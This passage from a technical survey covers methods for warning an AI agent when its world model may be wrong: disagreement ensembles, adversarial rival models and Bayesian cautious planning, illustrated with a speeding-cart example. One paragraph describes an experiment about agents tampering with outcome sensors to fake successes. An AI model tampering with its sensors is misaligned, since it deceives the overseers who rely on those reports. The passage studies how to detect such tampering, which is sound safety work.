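| Digit joined to a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours, unfamiliar hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT gained much less on tasks where the simple feature predicted the answer less perfectly. It gained 2.7 points on the original bird photographs and 0.7 points on pictures of household and office objects, and the latter gain is within the noise. Forcing models to disagree helps when two explanations fit the data well and ordinary training learns the wrong one.

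For safety, the agent needs a warning more than it needs the right answer, and D-BAT seems to supply one. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five categories of photographs, then showed them pictures of other things. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen category a probability above 0.9, whereas D-BAT's probabilities mostly stayed below 0.7. D-BAT was 0.8 points less accurate on the familiar categories. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses the same idea during training. It gives several heads on one network different biases towards the unlabelled data, and treats the examples on which they disagree as likely outliers.

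### Why the worst disagreement should bound the error

Pagliardini and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to look for the greatest possible disagreement. Let *H* be the set of models that fit the labelled data best, *h*<sub>1</sub> the model in use, and *h*\* the true rule in the new setting. Write *L*<sub>new</sub>(*h*, *h*′) for how often two models differ there. Nobody can compute *L*<sub>new</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*\*), the error that matters, because *h*\* is unknown. But if *h*\* is itself a member of *H*, then it is one of the rivals, and *h*<sub>1</sub> cannot differ from it more than from the most contrary rival of all:

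*L*<sub>new</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*\*) ≤ max<sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> ∈ *H*</sub> *L*<sub>new</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>)

D-BAT tries to find the rival that disagrees most with the first model, so the disagreement between its two models estimates the bound. If a model trained to disagree still predicts that a plan is safe, the agent has a better reason to go ahead than if five models trained without that goal all predict the same.

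The inequality relies on the assumption that at least one of the rules that best fit the labelled data is also right in the new setting. That assumption fails for an ensemble of near-copies of A, none of which allows for slipping, so their greatest disagreement puts no limit on the real error.

The estimate also needs a training procedure that finds the greatest disagreement. The count of how often two models differ changes in jumps, which gradient-based training cannot follow, so every method replaces it with a smooth approximation. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that a model can minimise two of the published approximations perfectly and still miss the greatest disagreement. They note that D-BAT's version has no guarantee of finding it either. Their replacement has this guarantee, and it found more disagreement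 than the older approximations in almost 80% of their tests. A rival that falls short of the maximum makes the bound too low, so the plan looks safer than it is.

A third problem is that a large enough network can memorise the labelled examples and reverse the first model's answer on every unlabelled one. The maximum disagreement is then 100% whatever the data are, so the bound is true but useless. Pagliardini and colleagues report a practical form of this problem. If it is easier to tell unlabelled examples from labelled ones than to learn a new feature, the second model does that and reverses the first model's answers on the unlabelled ones. On the cart's records, such a model would agree with A at the recorded speeds and predict a crash at whatever speeds were on the unlabelled list, which is model C again. The argument works only with some limit on which rivals count, such as a penalty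 on complicated ones.

### Disagreement without unlabelled examples

Both methods need examples from the new setting, and a developer may not have any. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, avoid the need by rewarding large weights. Developers usually penalise these, because they make a network's output change sharply. Here the sharp changes are the point. Each network in the ensemble, which they call DARE, minimises

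*L*(θ) − λ (1/*d*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log θ<sub>*k*</sub>²

where θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>*d*</sub> are its weights. The factor λ is a switch. After each batch it is 1 if the training error is at or below a chosen threshold τ, and the weights grow. It is 0 if the error is above τ, and the network goes back to fitting the data.

The weights that can grow without spoiling the fit are those attached to features that hardly register in the training data. For a simple linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues derived how much the *k*-th weight varies across the ensemble:

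σ<sub>*k*</sub>² = max( *C*/*s*<sub>*k*</sub>² − θ\*<sub>*k*</sub>², 0 )

Here *s*<sub>*k*</sub>² is the average squared size of feature *k* in the training data, θ\*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight that fits best, and *C* increases with τ. Suppose the cart's records include a floor wetness reading that is always close to zero. The fit then barely limits the weight on wetness, so the networks give it large and different values, and their predictions diverge on the first wet day. But in a linear model that uses squared speed as a feature, the records already tightly constrain that feature's weight, so the ensemble would mostly agree at 2.5 m/s. Deeper networks could disagree more there if some of their internal units respond only to high speeds.

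DARE has been the most natural fit for predicting quantities. De Mathelin and colleagues tested it on counting vehicles in traffic-camera images, scoring predictions by how improbable they made the true count, so lower is better. DARE scored 3.64 on unfamiliar cameras, against 6.04 for an ordinary ensemble, and 2.99 against 3.66 when a bus blocked much of the view. It did slightly worse than the ensemble with water drops on the lens (2.33 against 2.25) and on familiar cameras (1.18 against 1.03).

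The results for classifiers are harder to attribute to the large weights. After training on pictures of clothes, DARE scored 97.4 at telling handwritten digits from clothes, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while an ordinary ensemble scored 62.7. But de Mathelin and colleagues had to train DARE on squared error and drop the usual final step that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, because that step cancelled the effect of the weights. An ensemble with those two changes and no reward for large weights scored 93.0. The method also works poorly on convolutional layers, which are common in image networks and have fewer weights to enlarge.

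A developer can also create the unfamiliar examples. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for a classifier of satellite and aerial images. The training procedure blurs each image with 30% probability, trains all the heads to classify the clean images correctly, and rewards them for differing on the blurred ones. The developer still has to guess which kind of change will matter. Blurring the cart's camera images would not produce a rival model of what happens at higher speeds.

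### The case against relying on diversity

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, made the most thorough criticism of DivDis and D-BAT. They began with points in a square. The true rule separates the right half from the left half. The labelled points, however, all lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where "right half" and "lower half" give the same answers. Suppose that the first model has learned "lower half". What the second model learns depends on where the unlabelled points lie:

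| Unlabelled points | How often the two rules differ on them | D-BAT's second model | DivDis's second model, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the other two quarters | Always | The true rule | A diagonal boundary |
| Spread over the whole square | Half the time | The reverse of "lower half" | The true rule |

D-BAT trains a model to differ from the first on every unlabelled point, and DivDis trains one to differ on half of them. Each finds the true rule only if that rule happens to differ from the false one that often. When the unlabelled points are spread over the whole square, D-BAT learns a rule that differs from the false one more often than the true rule does, and that gets even the labelled points wrong. This happens because fit to the labels is only one term in the objective, and a strong enough disagreement term can outweigh it.

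Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with real images. On the digits and vehicles, D-BAT did best when the two features conflicted in all the unlabelled pictures, and DivDis did best when they conflicted in half of them. At other rates of conflict, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and neither changing α nor adding models restored it. A developer would have to know how often the intended rule conflicts with the shortcut in the new setting, which is hard to find out before identifying either.

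The choice of network matters almost as much. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on the bird photographs and on the household and office objects. The second-best choice scored between 10 and 20 points lower than the best, and no choice was best on both tasks. A developer also couldn't pick the network by its score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, because the network with the highest ImageNet score did poorly every time.

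The choice of network and the choice of unlabelled data also depend on each other. In an experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled pictures. With one set, a fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a convolutional network 56.7%. With the other set, they reached 55.4% and 77.0%. So a developer has to choose the network and the unlabelled data together.

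Diversity alone is not enough, because a network that can represent any rule can fit the labelled data and still give any combination of answers on the unlabelled cases. Twenty unlabelled yes-or-no cases allow more than a million combinations. Benoit and colleagues proved that for *n* unlabelled cases there is always a set of 2*n* − 1 models in which any two agree on at most half the cases and no model is right on more than half.

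The cart is an example with *n* = 2. Suppose it would crash at both 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. One rival predicts a crash only at 2.5, another only at 3.0, and a third at neither. Each pair differs on at least one speed, but none of the three is right about both, so a developer cannot choose a correct model from this set. An agent that stops whenever its models disagree would still stop at both speeds. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against relying on diversity to find the right answer than against using it to provide warnings.

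Adding more models did not help in practice either. On the bird photographs, D-BAT's accuracy on the worst group was 57.1% with two, three, four and five models. DivDis stayed close to 50% and got worse as the number of heads rose towards 64. Lee and colleagues had found that 20 heads together covered all the straight-line rules consistent with a toy dataset, but a deep network can represent many more rules than that.

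Benoit and colleagues suggested giving each model a different architecture. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) shows that a different kind of learner doesn't reliably make different mistakes. On a network-security dataset, replacing one of the learners with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, lowered the correlation between errors from 0.61 to 0.52. On records of diabetes patients, the same substitution raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70, and the learners disagreed less than half as often.

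### Disagreeing only where the models already differ

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, offer an answer to the problem of sweet spots. In their method, ACE, the developer specifies a minimum for how often the competing concepts differ in the new setting. Training then pushes the models to disagree on only that share of the examples, rather than on all or half of them.

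Two models can disagree on a yes-or-no question in two ways. For each unlabelled example, ACE computes the probability that the first model predicts no and the second predicts yes, *p*<sub>1</sub>(no) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(yes). It selects the examples where this probability is highest and trains both models to give those answers higher probability. Then it does the same for the opposite combination. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and a minimum disagreement of 10%, it would use 50 examples for each combination and leave out the other 900. The minimum starts at zero and rises during training, so small chance differences between the models grow into distinct rules.

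Daniels and colleagues proved that, when the labelled data leave the concepts fully entangled, the correct pair of concepts gets the lowest possible loss as long as the stated minimum is not above the true rate. With DivDis, the correct pair normally gets the lowest loss only when the true rate is 50%, and with D-BAT only when it is 100%.

The tests covered six image and text datasets and varied how often the two concepts conflicted in the unlabelled data, from 10% to 100% of cases. With its minimum conflict rate set to 10%, ACE was the best method when the true rate was 10% but did less well as the true rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it was the best at true rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. DivDis and D-BAT did best at the conflict rates the theory predicts. ACE's setting still matters, but a developer only has to choose a minimum that is at or below the true rate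 and reasonably close to it.

On the original bird photographs, whose labelled data include some birds on the wrong background, ACE outperformed DivDis mainly at recognising backgrounds. With the minimum at 50%, one ACE model recognised birds with 92.8% accuracy and the other recognised backgrounds with 90.7%. DivDis scored 91.0% and 72.9%. A rival that has cleanly learned the background is easier to understand and rule out than one that has learned a mixture.

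Another experiment comes closer to judging the results of an AI's actions. Sensors report whether an agent's actions led to a good outcome, but on hard tasks the agent may tamper with the sensors. The labelled data contain only cases without tampering, so "the outcome was good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" fit them equally well. Daniels and colleagues used ACE to train two classifiers that had to disagree about whether the outcome was good in some of the untrusted cases. Among the untrusted cases, about 10% of the reported successes were fake.

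ACE separated real successes from fake ones better than DivDis did on both datasets. A method that looks for traces of tampering did better than ACE on both, though by less than one point on one of them. That method uses the individual sensor readings, which ACE ignored, so ACE might be more useful against an agent that leaves no traces.

Choosing the minimum rate is still the weak point. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with a range of values and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This method gave a strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on the realistic ones, but they used the true answers to help choose the cut-off. ACE's models can also satisfy the objective by disagreeing about an unrelated feature while still fitting the labelled data.

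### From classifying pictures to predicting results

Unlabelled examples are easier to get for a world model than for a classifier. They are states and actions whose results nobody has recorded, and a planner can generate any number of them without carrying out the actions. They are also the cases that matter, because the agent may take those actions. A hospital has to collect new tissue images before D-BAT can use them, whereas the cart's planner can list candidate speeds.

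The reward for disagreement is harder to transfer. A yes-or-no answer has an opposite, but a stopping distance does not. If training rewarded the squared difference between two predicted distances, a rival could raise its reward without limit by predicting that the cart rolls for a kilometre, then for ten. Turning the prediction into a question about the plan avoids this. Suppose that the models only have to say whether the cart stops within the 5 m of free floor:

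| Speed considered | Model A | Model B | A rival that always contradicts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | Stops | Stops | Crashes |
| 1.8 m/s | Stops | Stops | Crashes |
| 2.5 m/s | Stops | Crashes | Crashes |
| 3.0 m/s | Stops | Crashes | Crashes |

D-BAT's term favours the last column over B, although the cart has stopped safely at speeds on either side of 1.2 m/s. DivDis's term cannot distinguish between the rivals. A gives the same answer at all four speeds, so its mutual information with B, the contrarian or a copy of itself is zero. The mutual information is also zero whenever the agent is judging a single action. ACE with a minimum of 50% could produce B, provided that the models already differed most at the two highest speeds. With a minimum of 25%, the models might disagree only at 3.0 m/s, and the agent would have no warning about the run at 2.5 m/s.

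There is also evidence that forced diversity becomes less useful as predictions become richer. Yunis trained ensembles of image classifiers whose internal representations had to differ. On a new set of categories, those representations gave 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ordinary ensembles. Yunis then trained small language models on children's stories and tested them on an encyclopedia in simple English. Yunis tried about a dozen ways of encouraging diversity, several of which compared the models' predictions directly, but none clearly improved on training the models separately.

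For internal representations, Yunis found that the language models changed how they encoded the text but hardly changed what they predicted. For a world model, predicting the next camera image is more like predicting the next word than choosing between two classes. The model has little spare capacity, and training it to differ from its rivals can change it in many ways that don't affect the plan. This is a reason to measure disagreement by the outcome that matters for the agent's task, such as whether the cart hits the wall.

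When the rivals do differ on that outcome, the agent still has to find out which is right, and more data of the same kind may not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the misleading feature behaves the same way in every setting the data come from, the reliable feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few varied settings can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. For the cart, a handful of runs on different floors would probably reveal more about slipping than a thousand on the same floor.

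Disagreement between models is also weaker evidence when they have been trained to disagree. If five separately trained models differ about a plan, that is some evidence that the data do not determine what the plan would do. If a model was rewarded for disagreeing, its disagreement is expected, and the useful measure is how much accuracy on the recorded data it lost by disagreeing. The agent can dismiss a rival that predicts a crash at 1.5 m/s, because that prediction contradicts a record. This test cannot separate B from C, since both fit the records perfectly.

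## Building a rival model against the agent's own plan

Models trained to disagree can differ about results that have no bearing on what the agent is about to do. A more direct test is to train a rival model that fits the recorded data but predicts that the agent's current plan will turn out badly. If training finds such a rival, the agent learns a specific way the plan might fail, such as the cart sliding into the wall.

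### A game between a policy and a model

Researchers usually set this up as a game. One player is the policy π, which training adjusts to raise its expected return. The other is a world model *T*, which training adjusts to lower that return, but only within a set *M* of models that still explain the data:

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>*T* ∈ *M*</sub> *J*<sub>*T*</sub>(π)

*J*<sub>*T*</sub>(π) is again the return that *T* predicts for π. Researchers use "pessimism" to mean judging each policy by its worst result across a set of models.

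Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned this game into a practical method for offline reinforcement learning. They start from *T*<sub>fit</sub>, the ordinary model that makes the recorded results most probable, and define the set as

*M* = { *T* : average over the data of TV(*T*<sub>fit</sub>, *T*)² ≤ ξ }

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. It is 0 if their predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The number ξ limits how much the rival model can differ from the ordinary model on the recorded states and actions.

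Earlier theoretical work proved two guarantees for this game, both assuming that the true dynamics are among the models considered. The agent's return in the real world is at least as high as its return in the adversary's worst-case model. The learned policy is also nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the data cover.

MOPO deducts reward for uncertain steps without changing the predicted events. An adversarial model changes the events, which makes it easier to inspect how the plan could fail. Rigter and colleagues suggest using such imagined worst cases to help people understand a policy, and a safeguard could show these cases to the person it consults.

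### How RAMBO trains the adversary

Nobody has a practical way to find the exact worst model in the set, so RAMBO replaces the limit ξ with a penalty. The standard way to do this is to add the two quantities together, with a weight that sets how much the distance from *T*<sub>fit</sub> counts. Rigter and colleagues kept the weight fixed, moved it to the other term and swapped the distance for the usual model-fitting loss. With φ for the model's adjustable parameters, training minimises

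*L*(φ) = λ *J*<sub>φ</sub>(π) − average over the data of log *T*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*)

The first term falls as the policy does worse inside the model. The second falls as the model makes the recorded next states and rewards more probable. Most of the experiments used a λ of 0.0003, so fitting the data dominates wherever there are data.

The slope of the first term is harder to compute, because a policy's return depends on a whole imagined run. RAMBO estimates it from samples:

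∇<sub>φ</sub> *J*<sub>φ</sub>(π) = average of ( *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ) ∇<sub>φ</sub> log *T*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*)

The average covers the states that the policy reaches inside the model, the actions it takes there and the results that the model predicts. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return expected from taking action *a* in state *s*, *V*(*s*′) is the return expected from the next state onwards, and γ discounts future rewards. The bracket is positive when a sampled result is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Minimising *L* makes better-than-expected results less probable and worse-than-expected results more probable. If the cart's model predicts a crash in one imagined run out of 50, each update makes that crash a little more likely in the model. Policies are commonly trained with the same formula, but it then changes the probabilities of actions instead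 of results.

The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Train seven networks on the data in the ordinary way and keep the five that best predict held-out records.
2. Starting from recorded states, run the policy inside the models for two or five steps and store the imagined results.
3. Improve the policy and its value estimates for 1,000 updates, on batches that are half recorded and half imagined.
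4. Change the models for 1,000 updates on *L*, with recorded results for the fitting term and newly imagined ones for the adversarial term.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 2,000 rounds in all.

### What the adversary changed in tests

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that picks a number between −1 and 1. The number determines the next state, and higher states earn more reward. The records cover only actions from −0.3 to 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3. An ordinary model fitted the records well, but outside that range it happened to predict that an action near 1 leads to the best state. A policy trained in that model therefore chose an action near 1.

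They then ran RAMBO for 15 rounds with λ at 0.03. The model still predicted the recorded results accurately, but it now predicted poor next states for actions outside the recorded range. The policy settled on an action of about 0.3. The adversary showed only that the data gave no reason to expect a good result from an action of 1, not what that action really does.

In a second example, the records covered four separate bands of actions. RAMBO's value estimates for actions between the bands were too optimistic at first and became pessimistic only as the adversary trained, which gave the policy time to find the best band. RAMBO averaged 1.49 over 20 runs, close to the best band's reward of 1.5. COMBO, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions from the start, averaged 1.41 because its policy sometimes got stuck in a worse band.

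In 2022, RAMBO had the best overall score on a set of simulated walking and running tasks. The table gives averages on the same 0-to-100 scale used earlier for MOReL and MOPO.

| Method | 12 locomotion datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 68.9 | 11.2 |
| RAMBO without adversarial training | 57.9 | 7.6 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| COMBO | 64.1 | 22.9 |
| MOPO | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| CQL, which uses no world model | 64.0 | 50.6 |

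The average score in the first row is not entirely due to the adversary. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset and reported the best, and one of the three turned the adversary off by setting λ to zero. That setting scored highest on four of the 12 locomotion datasets. If only runs with an active adversary are counted, the average drops to 65.5, barely above MOReL's. The effect also varied by robot. With five-step imagined runs, the adversary raised a one-legged hopper's score from 47.5 to 92.8 on one dataset and from 36.7 to 93.5 on another, but it lowered a two-legged walker's from 85.0 to 62.1.

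The maze results are more troubling if an adversarial model is meant as a safeguard. Rigter's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, mentions evidence that planners with learned models do badly in mazes because they leave familiar states and run into walls. An adversarial model should prevent this. Rigter leaves open whether the learned models were simply too inaccurate or the approach has a deeper limit.

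### Comparing the plan with a trusted policy

Many systems already have a rule that people trust, such as never driving the cart faster than 1.5 m/s. ARMOR, the method that Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, judges a new policy by how much it gains or loses against such a reference policy:

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>*T* ∈ *M*</sub> [ *J*<sub>*T*</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>*T*</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub>) ]

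*M* is again a version space, here the set of models whose fitting loss is within a margin α of the best model's. Relative pessimism comes from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the adversary was an estimate of future reward rather than a world model.

ARMOR's main guarantee has a short proof. The reference policy scores zero against itself in every model, so the best worst-case score is at least zero. If the version space contains the true dynamics, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the reference in reality, whether or not the data cover the states the reference visits.

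An example with five cells in a row shows why this can help. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end. The records contain only moves to the left, while the reference always goes right. An ordinary pessimistic learner goes left because it has no evidence about the right. ARMOR's adversary looks for the model in which the learner does worst relative to the reference. In that model the right end has a high reward, so the learner can match the reference only by going right too.

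Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and often took actions missing from the data. ARMOR did no worse than the reference on any of them by their criterion, which only required the confidence intervals to overlap, and did clearly better on five. ARMOR needed one network for its world model, whereas RAMBO used five. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't hold if training fails to make the adversary strong enough.

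The choice of reference is critical for a safeguard. Suppose the cart can run at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s, and a run scores its speed if the cart stops in time and −2 if it crashes. Suppose also that the version space contains model A and model B, and that the wheels slip in model B.

| Objective | Worst score at 1.5 m/s | Worst score at 2.5 m/s | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO's | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 m/s |
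| ARMOR's, with 1.5 m/s as the reference | 0 | −3.5 | 1.5 m/s |
| ARMOR's, with 2.5 m/s as the reference | −1 | 0 | 2.5 m/s |

In the last row, slowing down does worst if A is right, because the cart loses a point of speed for nothing. ARMOR therefore keeps the fast run, even though B predicts a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved more generally that ARMOR cannot improve on a policy that is best under even one model in the version space. An agent that used its own plan as the reference would therefore get that plan back, so the reference has to be something that people have independent reason to trust.

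### Drawing rivals from a belief

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object that taking the worst case over a set of models gives an improbable model in the set as much weight as a probable one. Their method, PMDB, starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate model. At every imagined step, it draws *N* models from the belief, ranks them by how well the policy is expected to do afterwards, and continues with the *k*-th worst. The experiments used *N* = 10 and *k* = 2.

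Guo and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to planning with a different belief, in which each model's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to

*w* = *F*<sup>*k*−1</sup> (1 − *F*)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup>

*F* is the share of the original belief assigned to models that predict a worse result. The factor is largest when *F* = (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), or about 11% with these settings. With *N* = *k* = 1, the method is ordinary planning over an ensemble. With *k* = 1 and a very large *N*, it approaches pure worst-case planning.

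Suppose the belief gives A 80% and B 20%. With an ordinary average, the cart's run at 2.5 m/s scores 1.6 and a slower run scores 1.5, so the planner prefers the fast run. In PMDB, B determines the score whenever it turns up at least twice in ten draws, which happens 62% of the time. The fast run's score drops to about −0.3, and the planner slows down. If B starts with a probability of only 1%, however, it determines the score just 0.4% of the time. With these settings, PMDB gives extra weight to rival models that the belief considers fairly likely and reduces the weight of those it considers very unlikely. That is useful against a contrived rival like C, but dangerous if the belief gives too little weight to a real hazard.

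PMDB averaged 88.2 over 18 benchmark datasets without any tuning for individual tasks, compared with 65.1 for MOReL. On the nine datasets shared by the PMDB, ARMOR and RAMBO experiments, the published scores average 96 for PMDB, 88 for ARMOR and 84 for RAMBO. But PMDB doesn't build any rival models. Its belief in these experiments was an ordinary ensemble with equal weights, and if every member is a near-copy of A, no reweighting will turn one into B. The scores also measure how well the policies performed, so they are weak evidence of whether the models that constrained those policies predicted real failures.

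### Letting the policy anticipate the adversary

RAMBO alternates between improving the policy with the model held fixed and changing the model with the policy held fixed. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that this alternation isn't guaranteed to converge, and argue that it often makes the policy too cautious. For example, the cart's policy might slow to 1.9 m/s, and the adversary might then change the model so that the wheels slip at 1.8 m/s.

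Their method, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower. The worst model φ\* depends on the policy's parameters θ, so the policy climbs the full slope

d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + (∂φ\*/∂θ)<sup>T</sup> ∂*J*/∂φ

RAMBO's policy update uses only the first term and omits the second, which accounts for how the adversary will respond when the policy changes. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already described leader-and-follower games between a policy and a model, but in those games the model was trained to predict the data well.

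Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL on 12 simulated-robot datasets with random noise in the robots' movements, and on three control tasks for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. They report the best results to date on both. Without the noise, ROMBRL matched the leading methods and beat RAMBO. It still averages its limit on the adversary over recorded states and actions, so it improves the search for the worst model but doesn't better determine which models are reasonable in unfamiliar states.

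### Worst plausible outcomes for robots

In robot experiments in 2026, Seo and Bajcsy cut a Franka arm's failures by searching for the worst plausible outcome. Their world model represents a scene as a list of about 1,000 numbers computed from camera images. Many of these lists correspond to no physical scene, and an adversary free to choose any of them can always find a disaster.

Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, trains a small network to alter the world model's predicted distribution at each step to bring the robot as close to failure as possible. The altered distribution has to stay within a set distance of the original, and a separate detector penalises predicted states that look unlike the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both thresholds with conformal prediction on held-out runs. Unlike the limits in RAMBO and ROMBRL, these two limits apply at every imagined state, including states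 absent from the recorded data.

The first experiment used a simulated car that hidden forces could push off course, because the true worst outcome could be computed from every state. The table shows how often each version misjudged whether the car could avoid an accident.

| Version | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| LUCID | 2.3% | 6.6% |
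| LUCID without the detector | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| LUCID with twice the permitted distance | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| LUCID with half the permitted distance | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The adversary corrected serious overoptimism, but only within a narrow range of settings. Doubling one threshold made the adversary reject nearly three quarters of the safe states.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilted one block to slide a second onto a third, while the second block's weight, friction and bounciness varied and were hidden from the robot. One control policy succeeded 44% of the time alone and 73% with LUCID as a safety filter. Without the detector, the filtered policy never succeeded, because the adversary generated physically impossible falls and the filter kept interfering. The arm still failed outright in 43% of those runs, so the extra caution added little safety. LUCID also raised success from 43% to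 81% when the physics never varied and the only uncertainty came from the limits of the cameras and the model.

The real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and it compared eight candidate movements by their imagined worst outcomes. An adversary without the detector predicted failure for good and bad movements alike, so its predictions didn't help the robot choose. Contrived rival models weaken a safeguard in the same way, because if they produce an objection to every plan, the objections don't help distinguish good plans from bad ones.

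### Which rivals the adversary could build for the cart

Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their set does not restrict a model where there are no data. The distance from the ordinary model is averaged over recorded states and actions, so predictions elsewhere do not affect it. Even within the records, a limit of ξ = 0.001 could let the adversary be completely wrong about one record in every thousand.

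The weight λ balances the adversarial term against the fitting term, but in an unfamiliar state there is no data to fit, so a smaller λ mainly makes the model's predictions there worsen more slowly. Rigter and colleagues found that when λ was too small, the adversary had no effect because the model changed too little during training. When λ was too large, the value estimates could become extremely negative. The remaining constraint is the model's architecture, which determines what the adversary can express.

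| What the adversary can adjust | Rivals that fit the cart's records | Result for the run at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Only *k*, in the rule "distance is *k* times the speed squared" | Neither B nor C | Approved |
| Also a speed above which the wheels slip, and how much this lengthens the stop | B and harsher versions of it | Rejected |
| Any curve, through a large network | B, C and countless others | Rejected |

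In the first row, a crash at 2.5 m/s would require a *k* above 0.8, which the recorded stops rule out, so the adversary finds nothing.

In the second row, the adversary produces B, but nothing makes it stop there. B allows a run at 2 m/s, and another model that fits the records equally well also rules out that run. In that model, the wheels start to slip at 1.51 m/s, and slipping makes the stop ten times as long. As the policy slows down, the adversary can keep lowering the speed at which the wheels slip, until the cart is back at 1.5 m/s. The policy in RAMBO's example moved back to 0.3 in the same way.

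With a large network, B and C get the same loss, since both fit the records and both predict a crash at 2.5 m/s. How the network generalises determines which one it learns. Networks tend to change smoothly, so lowering the prediction at one speed usually lowers it at neighbouring speeds too, which produces a model more like B. The continuing game also favours B. If the model predicts a crash only at exactly 2.5 m/s, the policy can switch to 2.49 m/s, and the adversary then has to cover a wider range. A safeguard that checks one finished plan lacks this protection, because the plan is fixed and a single exception like C is enough to reject it.

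The adversary can also miss B even when its network could represent it. Suppose the ordinary model predicts that the cart will stop after 3.12 m, give or take a centimetre. Every imagined run then ends safely with the same score, so the bracket in RAMBO's gradient is zero and the adversary has no gradient to follow. Scoring each run by how much floor is left would help, because slightly longer stopping distances would then score slightly lower, and training could increase the predicted distance step by step.

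LUCID would probably reject C, but it would miss B as well, because its limits keep the predicted stop close to the original 3.12 m. Seo and Bajcsy note that their adversary cannot recover outcomes the world model never learned to represent.

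## Keeping every plausible hypothesis and heeding the most cautious

A search for models that fit the cart's records can't tell B from C, because both fit perfectly. A Bayesian approach separates them by weight. The agent starts with a very large set of hypotheses about the world, each with a prior, which is its weight before any data come in. Data raise the weight of hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the weight of the others, and the resulting weight is the posterior. B and C are in the set from the start, so nobody has to train or build a rival. The agent has to find the most cautious hypothesis that still has enough weight to count as plausible, and act as if it were true.

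Guo and colleagues objected to worst-case planning because it gives an improbable model in the set as much influence as a probable one. The Bayesian version also does this, but it selects the hypotheses in its set by weight, so the choice of cut-off matters a great deal.

### How simplicity sets the weights

The posterior weight of a hypothesis *h* after data *D* is

*w*(*h* | *D*) = *w*(*h*) *P*<sub>*h*</sub>(*D*) / Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *w*(*g*) *P*<sub>*g*</sub>(*D*)

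where *w*(*h*) is the prior and *P*<sub>*h*</sub>(*D*) is the probability that *h* gave to the data. If two hypotheses gave the data the same probability, the ratio of their weights stays where the prior put it. That is the situation of A, B and C, so the prior has to do all the work.

A common simplicity penalty halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. Suppose B needs 10 more bits than A because it must state the speed at which the wheels slip and how much longer the stop becomes. C needs 25 more because it must specify one exact speed and attach an unexplained crash to it.

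| Model | Extra bits | Weight relative to A | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| B | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.001 |
| C | 25 | 1/33,554,432 | 0.00000003 |

A thousand more runs at 1.5 m/s would leave these shares unchanged, but a single run above 2 m/s would distinguish A from B. A small sample of models can also easily miss a serious rival. If someone drew five models at random in proportion to these shares, B would be among them about once in 200 attempts.

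The bit counts are assumptions, and they depend on the language used to write the hypotheses. This dependence is one of several objections to using simplicity as a guide.

### An agent that acts on the worst model it still believes

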